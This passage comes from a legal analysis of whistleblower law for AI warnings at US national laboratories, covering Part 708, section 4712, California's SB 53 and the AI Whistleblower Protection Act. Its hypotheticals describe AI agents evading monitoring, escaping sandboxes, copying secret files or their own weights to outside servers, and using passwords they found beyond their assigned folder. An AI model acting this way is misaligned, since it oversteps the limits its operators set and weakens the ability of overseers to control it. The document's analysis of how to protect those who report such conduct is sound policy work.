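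Section 4712 does not currently protect refusals, though the House bill on contractors' whistleblower rights would protect employees who refuse unlawful orders. Since 2017 the law has expressly protected federal civil servants who refuse to obey an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation. An employee of the National Energy Technology Laboratory could therefore refuse to run an illegal search of medical records, but a contractor's employee at Sandia could not rely on the same right.

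The engineer at Sandia can still partly protect herself by explaining her refusal in writing. If she e-mails her manager that she will not run the search because she believes it violates the Privacy Act, the e-mail is also a report to her employer, which Part 708 may protect. The laboratory would say it dismissed her for disobeying an order, not for sending the e-mail. If the e-mail contributed to the dismissal, the laboratory would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the disobedience alone.

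## California's AI safety law and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Neither Part 708 nor section 4712 mentions AI, so an employee who relies on them must fit her warning into language written for other dangers. A newer state law and a pending federal bill address AI dangers explicitly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some employees of AI developers since January 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect far more people, including most laboratory staff, but it does not appear to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026.

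### Whom SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its whistleblower clause applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same figure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

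The clause protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who runs safety tests at Anthropic would very probably qualify. Coxon might not have, because his job was to train models, not to manage their risks.

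### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 does something that the Federal Circuit declined to do in *Chambers*, which is to put numbers on the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The model must also do one of these things:

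- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item describes a dangerous capability, and the other two mostly describe misalignment. Under the second item, an employee does not have to show that software, or anyone at the company, intended to commit a crime, which avoids part of the difficulty in the Medicare case.

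The definition excludes information a model provides that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a toxin recipe in a textbook. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

These thresholds reverse the result in the earlier example of the two invented dangers. The robot with a 1-in-2 chance of injuring one visitor was the easier case under the federal danger test, but SB 53 would not protect a warning about it. The model has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of harming 10,000 people, which is 200 times the casualty threshold if the injuries are serious. The argument would be about whether that chance is "material", and the law gives no figure for that.

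The single-incident rule can produce odd results. If a model helped 40 poisoners kill two people each in separate attacks, 80 people would die, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

### What an employee may report, and to whom

Under one of the law's two tests, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe her information shows that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk apply in addition to the familiar danger test, so a warning like Coxon's would still fail for lack of detail.

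The law may not protect an employee who warns of a computer intrusion that would damage only property. Suppose she reports that escaped agents could wipe out $2 billion of companies' data without hurting anybody. That loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold, so the risk is catastrophic by definition, but she must still show a danger to "public health or safety". She could argue that the legislature must have meant property losses to count, since otherwise the property half of the definition would have no effect in the whistleblower clause. The developer could answer that the definition would still matter elsewhere, because it also determines what companies must plan for. I expect a sympathetic court would prefer her reading, but no court appears to have decided the point.

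She can also report a violation of SB 53's own safety rules, and for many employees this second category will be more useful than the first. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. A company that breaks its own safety promise can therefore violate the law in California, though the same breach would probably fail the illegality test at a national laboratory. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee could prove that a report was late by showing when the developer discovered the incident and when it reported it.

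She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. "Federal authority" appears broad enough to include CISA, though it is doubtful that CISA qualifies as a recipient under either Part 708 or section 4712. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

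### Could a national laboratory be a frontier developer?

Testing someone else's model does not make a laboratory a frontier developer under SB 53, and fine-tuning one does so only if the laboratory itself uses computing power on the scale the law describes. SB 53 therefore does not protect a tester who examines a commercial model at Sandia, even if the model's developer is a frontier developer, because the developer does not employ her.

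A laboratory that trained its own model could cross the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A supercomputer that sustained 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second would reach it in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. The largest laboratory machines are roughly in that range for the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. Such a run would occupy most of a national machine for that whole period, and no laboratory appears to have announced one.

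Even then, the employee would face several objections. At Lawrence Berkeley, her employer is the University of California, and California courts have often held that general rules in the state's Labor Code do not bind the university. A private contractor, such as the company that runs Lawrence Livermore, could not make that argument, but it could point out that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A contract that did not address whistleblowing would create no such conflict. The contractor might also claim that its work for the Energy Department is "lawful activity of the federal government", though that claim would be much weaker if she had reported that the work was unlawful.

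SB 53 matters to laboratory staff mostly as a model of how a legislature can define AI danger, while the federal bill could directly change their legal position.

### What the federal bill treats as a violation

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect information about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". The first of two kinds of AI violation is any violation of federal law, including rules and regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI or takes place during it.

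This is broader than the illegality test in either existing law because the violation need not be substantial, as Part 708 requires, or relate to a federal contract, as section 4712 requires. The data engineer who reported a search of former workers' medical records would need only a reasonable belief that her manager had broken the Privacy Act. The words "committed during" might also cover a breach with little to do with AI, such as unpaid overtime on a team that trains models, though a court could well reject that reading.

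The federal bill does not protect people for reporting violations of state law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that a researcher who reported a breach of California's SB 53 would therefore get no protection from it. They want Congress to extend the bill to violations of state AI laws. The gap is smaller for laboratory staff, because under the Energy Department's guide to Part 708, reporting a breach of a state limit on working hours can be protected.

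The second form of AI violation is a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public health, public safety or national security. Smulison writes in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, that this part is significant because AI can create serious risks before lawmakers have prohibited anything. That is true, and the provision would help a programmer at a company with no government work. Laboratory staff already have a danger test that does not require illegality, so their gain would be protection for warnings about dangers to national security.

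### Danger to national security

Suppose an AI agent at a weapons laboratory starts copying files on the security of warhead shipments to a server that the laboratory does not control. A tester who reported this would probably not meet the existing danger test, because nobody's health is obviously at risk yet. The most important thing the bill would add for her is protection for reporting a danger to the country.

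She would still have to be specific. The bill reuses the words "substantial and specific danger", so a tribunal would probably apply the *Chambers* factors to this new kind of harm. A warning that careless AI work may help China is too general. She would have a stronger claim if she warned that the agent copied 300 files on Tuesday, that the outside server is still accepting connections and that the agent runs again tonight.

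The bill does not define national security, which could help either the employee or the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face targeted a private company, and an employee could not assume that every large theft of code threatens the nation. She would need to show, for instance, that a defence agency relied on the stolen credentials. But a laboratory could hardly insist on a narrow definition when its own managers describe much of its work as national security.

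This protection is weaker for workers who need a security clearance. Courts following *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, have generally refused to review the executive's decisions about who may hold one, and the bill does not mention clearances. If the department revoked the tester's clearance after her report and the laboratory then dismissed her for lacking it, courts might refuse to review the revocation.

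### Models that somebody could steal

An AI security vulnerability is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. The tester does not have to show that anyone would get hurt or that anyone is trying to steal the technology. If she finds the weights of a leading model on a shared drive that 2,000 people can read, she has a strong claim. Neither Part 708 nor section 4712 has a category like this, so under those provisions she would need to identify a security rule that had been broken or show that managers had been grossly negligent about the drive.

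The category covers theft of an AI model, but not a theft that AI agents commit, such as escaping from a test and copying a company's customer data, because that doesn't allow anyone to acquire the model. If the agents could also copy their own weights to an outside server, that would probably qualify, since whoever controlled the server could then take the weights.

"Emerging" technology means a system whose performance, complexity or autonomy is comparable to the state of the art, or beyond it, at the time of the lapse. One of the three is enough. People will argue about what "comparable" means. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber tests, and a court would have to decide whether a closed model that far behind was still comparable to the best. The text also does not settle whether to compare a system with others in its field or with AI systems generally.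 A laboratory's specialised model for simulating plasma might be the best in its field and yet far less capable than a commercial chatbot at everything else.

The bill also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. This exclusion probably does not cover chatbots, because the AI is the product itself. An employee worried about the writing assistant in her laboratory's office software would have a weaker case for protection.

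### Which employers the bill would reach

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people than the current and former AI company workers described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It defines an employer as any person engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting commerce, who pays someone for work. A contractor that runs a laboratory hires staff, buys equipment from other states and sells research services, so the definition would cover both the Honeywell subsidiary at Sandia and Battelle at Pacific Northwest. Former employees and independent contractors could also bring claims.

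The bill may not protect staff at Lawrence Berkeley or Ames National Laboratory, because state universities run both labs. The Supreme Court usually presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include a state, and the University of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley, would also claim sovereign immunity. Iowa State University, which runs Ames, could make the same arguments.

Gitau and colleagues also worry about evaluators who test a developer's model while working for another organisation. These evaluators have no employment contract with the developer, so the developer could cut off their access or press their employers to drop them without breaking the bill's rule. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

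A Sandia tester would be in that position if she examined a model on loan from its developer. But the bill would still protect some of her reports, because it does not require the violation to be her own employer's. If she told her supervisor at Sandia that the developer had ignored a dangerous flaw, and Sandia fired her to please the developer, she could bring a claim against Sandia. She would have no claim against the developer, and the bill would not protect her for contacting the developer herself.

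### The phrase "lawful act"

The bill forbids retaliation for a "lawful act" of providing information. Congress used the same phrase in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud. The word "lawful" rarely matters at most companies, but it could matter more than any other part of the bill at a weapons laboratory.

MacLean won at the Supreme Court because a regulation could not make his disclosure one that was "specifically prohibited by law". He might have lost under the bill's "lawful act" condition, which excludes more disclosures. An employee who breaks a valid regulation on secret information has arguably not acted lawfully, even if no statute specifically forbids what she did. The bill would therefore give laboratory staff a right to report dangers to national security but withhold it from anyone who breaks a secrecy rule in making the report,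 and reports about national security are the most likely to contain secrets.

The bill has no special procedure for classified information, so the tester would need to handle a secret transcript as carefully as she does under Part 708. She could send a congressional office an unclassified message asking to meet with cleared staff.

A confidentiality agreement should not have the same effect, because the bill provides that no contract can waive the rights it creates. That provision would mean little if breaking such an agreement made a report unlawful. It is less certain whether the tester could safely reveal trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal them in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. If the tester reports a danger and no law has been broken, that immunity may not help her, and she would be wise to leave out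 any technical detail the official does not need.

Carpenter could have argued that giving information to the FBI was lawful even if hacking the intruders' machines to get it was not. The text gives that argument some support, because the act that must be lawful is "providing information".

### Who may receive the report

The list of recipients suits AI better than either existing list. It includes the attorney general, the appropriate regulatory official, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it covers anyone with supervisory authority over the employee and anyone she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the misconduct.

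The tester's message to her manager would therefore count whether or not a research manager is responsible for addressing misconduct, a question open to dispute under section 4712. A report to the FBI would clearly count. CISA can reasonably be considered a regulatory agency because a 2022 law requires it to write rules on reporting cyber incidents.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general. The bill may already include some of them, since it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", while the matching line of Sarbanes-Oxley includes the word "federal". But it would be risky for an employee with other options to rely on that omission.

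The list of protected recipients does not include journalists, victims or the public. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting public disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, with an exception for classified information. They concede that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the US.

### What a laboratory employee would gain and lack

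The bill would supplement Part 708 and section 4712 without replacing them. The table shows how much each would help with six warnings, leaving aside the dispute over "failure to appropriately respond".

| Warning | Part 708 and section 4712 now | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is copying weapons files, with no clear physical danger | Only through illegality or gross mismanagement | Danger to national security |
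| Thousands of people can copy a leading model's weights | Only through illegality or gross mismanagement | AI security vulnerability |
| A manager uses AI to break a minor federal rule | Section 4712, if the breach relates to a federal contract | Violation of federal law |
| A robot endangers three technicians | Part 708; doubtful under section 4712 | Doubtful, because danger to employees is not listed |
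| Managers run tests very badly, with no danger or illegality | Gross mismanagement | Not covered |
| An employee refuses to run an unlawful search | Not protected as a refusal | Not protected as a refusal |

The remedies are stronger. A successful employee would get her job back with double back pay, interest, damages and legal costs. If the Labor Department did not decide her complaint within 180 days, she could sue and ask for a jury.

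Under the federal bill, an employee would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing. The complaint would follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower statute, which allows 90 days to file. Legal 500 contrasts the bill's six-year period with a three-year one under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but the six years apply to the lawsuit. A court might decide that the 90-day limit does not carry over. Until one did, the employee should assume that she has no longer than under Part 708. She should also get advice before filing, since pursuing another legal remedy can bar a Part 708 complaint based on the same facts.

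The ban on waivers addresses a problem that AI companies' staff have faced. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. Gitau and colleagues propose going further by forbidding employers even to use agreements that discourage reports. They would also have the law state that back pay includes equity. That change would matter at Anthropic, where self-reported figures they cite suggest that equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay, but it would matter little at a national laboratory. Their proposal to protect visa holders from retaliation through their immigration status would matter at both.

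### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Section 4712 protects an employee who reasonably believes that she is revealing a danger. The bill, read literally, protects one who reveals somebody's failure to deal with a danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that this small change could cause a lot of trouble, for three reasons:

- The employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, a double burden that no comparable statute imposes.
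- The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts would need years to work out what it means.
- An employer could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and claim that the employee had no protection.

They allow that the wording may have been an innocent drafting choice, and they recommend deleting it.

The timing problem seems to me worse than any of these. On Monday morning the tester discovers that an agent can read the warhead shipment files. She tells her manager at noon, and he dismisses her at five. When she told him, nobody had yet failed to respond, because nobody else knew. *Fuerst* shows that a court can take this argument seriously, since the employee in that case lost because the warning was about mismanagement that had not yet happened. On this reading, the bill would protect her only if she warned again after her first warning had gone unanswered.

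Requiring a whistleblower to establish two beliefs also lowers her chance of protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a tribunal is 70% likely to accept her belief about the danger and 60% likely to accept her belief about the response. If the two findings are independent, her chance of protection falls from 70% to 42%. In practice the findings would be correlated, because strong evidence of a danger makes a weak response look worse.

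The text supports a better reading of the bill. It protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and the definition of a violation includes the failure to respond. So she would have to show only that a reasonable person could think the response inadequate, not that it was. If the laboratory fixed one hole in a sandbox and restarted the agents that had found it, she could reasonably call the response inadequate even if a tribunal later thought it sensible. This reading greatly weakens the complaint about cosmetic responses.

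The phrase also refers to a response to a danger, not to a complaint. A laboratory that knowingly runs an agent without a working shutdown switch has already failed to respond, whether or not anyone has objected. The bill also protects reports to colleagues with authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate" misconduct. The word "discover" suggests that Congress expected some reports to be the first that managers had heard of a problem. An employer could reply that such a colleague would be discovering another manager's failure to act, so the wording supports protecting first reports but does not settle the question.

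These arguments would probably protect most reports about a danger that managers know of or should know of. They help the tester on Monday less, because her manager had no reason to suspect anything. Deleting the phrase would protect her, with no obvious drawback for Congress. If the phrase stays, she should say in her first message what she thinks managers need to do and by when, and write again if the deadline passes. That would be little help if she were dismissed the same day.

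The phrase would harm laboratory staff less than staff at AI companies, because laboratory staff who warn of a danger to health or safety can fall back on Part 708 or section 4712, which protect warnings based on the danger alone. They have no such fallback for dangers to national security, so the flaw affects the part of the bill they need most.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. The bill, *S. 1792* (2025), went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,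 introduced the House version, H.R. 3460.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. The attempt probably failed. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on November 5, and no published account appears to report that the Senate passed it or to name an objector.

KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators of both parties blocked one another's requests to use the shortcut in the last week before the election campaign. Lau and colleagues counted two AI safety bills that Republican senators had stopped in September, but both may have been bills other than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. One was probably Senator John Kennedy's proposal for an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Senator Rand Paul objected because the requirement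 might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The other may have been a bill by Senator Mark Warner, to which a Republican also objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

Whistleblower bills can pass by unanimous consent. The Congressional Record shows Senator Gary Peters requesting it for S. 874, the Senate's bill to strengthen section 4712, and the Senate passed a version of the bill.

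Grassley's bill will expire if it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change of control would not necessarily hurt the bill, since three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats. Reintroducing it would also be the easiest time to remove the phrase "failure to appropriately respond".

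### The FRONTIER Act, Illinois and the European Union

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could also affect whistleblowers, though its main duties fall on companies. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explained that developers of the most capable models would have to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Each duty would give an employee a federal rule to cite under Grassley's bill, if both passed. But the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, told Saxena that the Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some employees would be worse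 off if it overrode SB 53's whistleblower clause before Congress had enacted a replacement. For staff at Argonne and Fermilab, both in Illinois, the state's frontier law, SB 315, probably matters less than its general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, so an employee reports a breach rather than a danger as such. The directive can also protect contractors' staff, and people who go public when official channels fail or the danger is imminent. Little of this would help a tester at Sandia, because the AI Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

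## Arguments for and against naming AI in contractor whistleblower law

Congress could protect more of the AI warnings that laboratory staff make by amending section 4712, without waiting for Senator Grassley's separate AI bill. The Energy Department could do much the same by amending Part 708 or its contracts with the laboratories. Either could make these changes with or without naming AI.

Suppose an evaluator at Sandia tests a model that the laboratory wants to use to sort research files. She tells the model to work in one folder. In 14 of 200 runs it opens files elsewhere, and in three of those it uses a password it found. The test network is isolated and holds dummy files, so nobody is harmed. The laboratory plans to put the model on a live network next month, and that network also serves a team that designs security devices for nuclear weapons. She reports her results to the compliance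 office, and the laboratory fires her.

Under existing law, she would probably lose. Her evidence is good, but it does not show how anyone could get hurt, so it fails the danger test. She knows of no regulation that limits how often a model may leave its folder. Her managers have only just learned of the results, so she can hardly accuse them of gross mismanagement.

Four changes could help her. The sample wording for each is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

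### Adding national security to the danger test

> a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety or to national security

Naming AI would add only a few words to either law, and the surrounding words would keep their established meaning. Gitau and colleagues count three decades of case law on the phrase "substantial and specific danger".

The evaluator would have to explain what the model could reach on the live network. If she wrote that the model had used passwords nobody gave it, and that the network holds designs for weapon security devices, she would have a good chance of winning. If the network held only published physics papers, she would probably lose, even though the model had behaved the same way.

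The change would also help people whose warnings have nothing to do with AI, such as Carpenter, the Sandia analyst who reported stolen military documents, so it would appeal to people who doubt that a law should single out one technology. But making the change in section 4712 would do little for staff who find a flaw while working for an intelligence agency, unless Congress also narrowed the exclusion for that work.

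### Adding a category for AI danger

> evidence that an AI system has repeatedly exceeded the limits its operators set, evaded monitoring or resisted shutdown, or can give expert help with a mass-casualty attack, if its current or planned use could foreseeably cause serious harm

The law would define serious harm to include death, serious injury, the loss of sensitive government data and long interruptions to essential services.

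The evaluator would probably qualify because the model repeatedly left its folder, the laboratory has set a date for using it, and a model that uses passwords it finds could foreseeably expose sensitive data. The condition about serious harm would exclude a warning about a chatbot that keeps ignoring an instruction to answer in one paragraph.

Much depends on how severe the harm must be for a warning to be protected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, criticises California's SB 53 for setting a harm threshold so high that many people with important information remain unprotected. The evaluator would be unprotected too, since she could not plausibly predict more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage from a file-sorting model.

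Legislators also have to decide whether to list the kinds of AI behaviour that employees are protected for reporting. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, advise them to leave open how AI might cause harm. A list written in 2026 could omit behaviour that evaluators first see in 2028. A catch-all such as "or otherwise behaves dangerously" would fill that gap but make it less clear to employees what the law covers.

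### Protecting reports of broken safety rules

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, proposes that Grassley's bill also protect employees who report that their employer failed to follow its own safety and security protocols. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), thinks this would have covered many of the concerns that AI company staff took to the press, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. She does not offer statutory wording, but a version for laboratories might read:

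> a failure by the contractor, or by the developer of an AI system that the contractor uses, to follow its own written safety or security rules for that system, if the failure creates a material risk of serious harm

The evaluator's claim would depend on the laboratory's written rules. If they require a panel to review any model that exceeds its limits in more than 2% of runs, her 7% figure would be enough to show that the model needed a review, and she could report managers once they scheduled the live connection without one. If the rules say only that managers will "consider" test results, she would have no violation to report.

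This change would therefore give laboratories a reason to promise less. A laboratory could also relax its rules just before connecting the model. The best remedy is to require laboratories to have adequate rules, which the Energy Department could do for its contractors. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

### Writing safety duties into laboratory contracts

The department already does something similar for workplace safety. Part 851, the rule that Pack relied on, requires a contractor to write a safety programme, obtain the department's approval and then work in accordance with it. A contractor that ignores its approved programme breaks a federal regulation as well as its own policy. An equivalent rule for AI might read:

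> Before connecting an AI system to a live network, the contractor must test it under a plan the Department has approved. The contractor must record each time the system exceeds its limits, notify the Department within five working days, and keep the system off live networks until the Department consents in writing.

The department would need to put these duties in a regulation as well as in the contract, because breaking a contract term does not by itself satisfy the illegality test. The regulation should also impose the duties directly on the contractor. If it only required officials to insert a clause, the contractor could argue that it had broken only its contract.

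If the laboratory missed the five-day deadline, the evaluator could prove a violation from the dates alone, without showing that the model was dangerous. But if the laboratory dismissed her on the day she reported her results, it would not yet have broken any of these duties. The department could protect her report from the moment she sent it by adding "a report that an approved AI safety plan requires" to Part 708's list of protected disclosures.

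Treating every boundary violation in a test as a breach by the laboratory would be a mistake, because it would give laboratories an incentive to test less or to set limits so loose that no model could exceed them.

The table shows who could make each change and how the evaluator would fare.

| Change | Who could make it | Would it protect the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Add national security to the danger test | Congress for section 4712; the department for Part 708 | Yes, if she shows what the model could expose on the live network |
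| Add a category for AI danger | Congress for section 4712; the department for Part 708 | Probably |
| Protect reports of broken safety rules | Congress for section 4712; the department for Part 708 | Only if managers broke a written rule that covers the model's behaviour |
| Put AI safety duties in a regulation and in contracts | The department | Once the laboratory misses a duty, or from the start if Part 708 also covers required reports |

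The Energy Department would normally have to invite public comment before changing its rules. It can change contract terms faster, because its standard laboratory contract has long let officials add department orders after notifying the contractor.

### Why supporters want a law that mentions AI

Many AI risks are not yet illegal, as thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter in June 2024. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give the example of a hypothetical company whose new model can, after some jailbreaking, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and they doubt that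 an employee fired after telling a government agency could challenge her dismissal.

Their argument is weaker at a national laboratory, because staff there can already rely on the danger test. The gap mostly affects people like the evaluator, who have evidence of worrying behaviour but cannot yet connect it to an injury.

Supporters can also argue that employees need to know in advance whether the law protects them. Tribunals disagreed about Chambers's statements for years, but an employee may have only an afternoon to decide whether to send an e-mail. The evaluator would learn more from a category that mentions evading monitoring than from the word "substantial."

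A new category of protected disclosures about AI would start with no case law. It would make the law more predictable only if it relied on facts an employee can check, such as whether a model exceeded its limits in three or more runs.

Some of the evidence supporters cite does not bear directly on this choice. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Luskin attributes nearly $53 billion of the government's civil recoveries between 1987 and 2023 to whistleblowers' tips. These figures concern fraud, and the law often pays people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. The figures are good evidence that insiders know things investigators miss, but they do not show that an anti-retaliation law brings out more warnings if it names a particular technology.

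### What earlier sector laws suggest

Congress has often written whistleblower laws for particular industries. Luskin's examples include nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

The nuclear law is the closest precedent for the laboratories. In 1978 Congress added protection for nuclear workers to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In 1992 it extended that protection to Energy Department contractors that the government indemnifies against nuclear accidents. Some laboratory staff therefore already have both general protection and protection specific to one technology. Congress kept the nuclear law when it enacted section 4712, which suggests that it does not see a general test as a reason to repeal a specific one.

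But the nuclear law mainly protects reports that someone has violated the nuclear safety statutes or the rules made under them. A reactor worker in 1978 could cite detailed regulations from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The evaluator at Sandia has no comparable AI rules to cite, so copying the nuclear law for AI would achieve little until someone wrote them. On this view, the department should start with the contract duties.

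The whistleblower law for rail workers is a closer model for a category covering AI danger. Bullock and Arnold point out that it protects reports of "hazardous safety or security conditions" without requiring the worker to identify a violation. But this standard is easier to apply to railways than it would be to AI, because more than a century of accidents has shown people what a hazardous track looks like.

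Sayidali and colleagues observe that Congress passed its financial whistleblower laws only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crisis, and they urge it not to wait for an AI catastrophe. If legislators act early, however, they have to guess which failures matter.

The financial laws also show that a law written for one sector can miss people it should protect. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Leahy and Grassley that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress closed this gap in 2010. Section 4712 already covers subcontractors and grantees, so amending it to name AI would avoid some of the disputes over coverage that a separate AI law might cause.

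A sector law can also avoid defining a technology. Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an October bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction includes many AI companies, so the bill could cover their workers without defining AI. It would offer less to laboratory staff, because the commission's authority generally does not extend to nonprofits such as Battelle.

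### Are the existing tests enough?

One objection is that naming AI in the law would mostly protect weak reports, because an employee whose AI warning doesn't qualify for protection has usually failed to explain it properly. Braga, Johnston, Pack and Busselman all made some progress under general tests because they had detailed evidence. The objection is hard to attribute to a named critic of AI whistleblower law, but a laboratory's lawyers would surely raise it.

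The evaluator's case is the best answer. She has 200 runs, complete logs and a date for the live connection, but she would still probably lose. The harm she can foresee is a loss of secrets rather than an injury, so more evidence of the same kind would not help her.

One argument against naming AI is that adding national security to the danger test would cover an employee who warns about a model. This argument is good for a weapons laboratory but weaker for Fermilab, which studies particle physics. There, the same model might delete years of irreplaceable data without endangering the country or anyone's health.

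Naming AI could also hurt employees. A court might conclude that Congress would not have added an AI category if the old danger test already covered AI, and then read the old test more narrowly. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that the new category does not limit the others.

### Definitions that are too wide or soon outdated

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in June 2025 that Grassley's bill would apply to "just about any AI system". It noted that the bill's definition includes systems that learn from experience and systems that perform tasks requiring human-like perception or planning. The firm did not oppose the bill but suggested that industry groups might want to comment on its scope, especially if it could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

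The definition closely follows one that Congress put in a defence law in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It still describes today's models reasonably well, so a wide definition can last. Narrow definitions date quickly. SB 53, for example, covers developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, developers could match such a model after two years with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far below the threshold.

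Drafters therefore have to accept some of one problem to avoid the other. A wide definition causes fewer problems in a whistleblower law than in a licensing law, provided the employee must also show a risk of serious harm. A laboratory's spam filter may count as AI, but hardly anyone could reasonably claim that it endangers sensitive data or essential services. If the department put the definition in a regulation, it could also update the definition without new legislation.

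### Turning research disputes into legal claims

Fisher Phillips also expects complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, "safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns". The evaluator's supervisor might honestly think her instruction to the model was ambiguous, because she told it to work in one folder but did not forbid it to read others. Such disagreements are common among scientists, but if he criticised her method in a performance review, his comments could become evidence in a retaliation case.

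The main reply is that protecting a whistleblower does not require deciding who is right about the model. Bullock and Arnold stress that Grassley's bill would impose no safety practices on companies and would not stop them from releasing a product. The supervisor could reject the whistleblower's analysis and connect the model as planned, as long as nobody punished her for the report. The reasonable belief standard would also defeat a claim that no informed, disinterested observer could accept.

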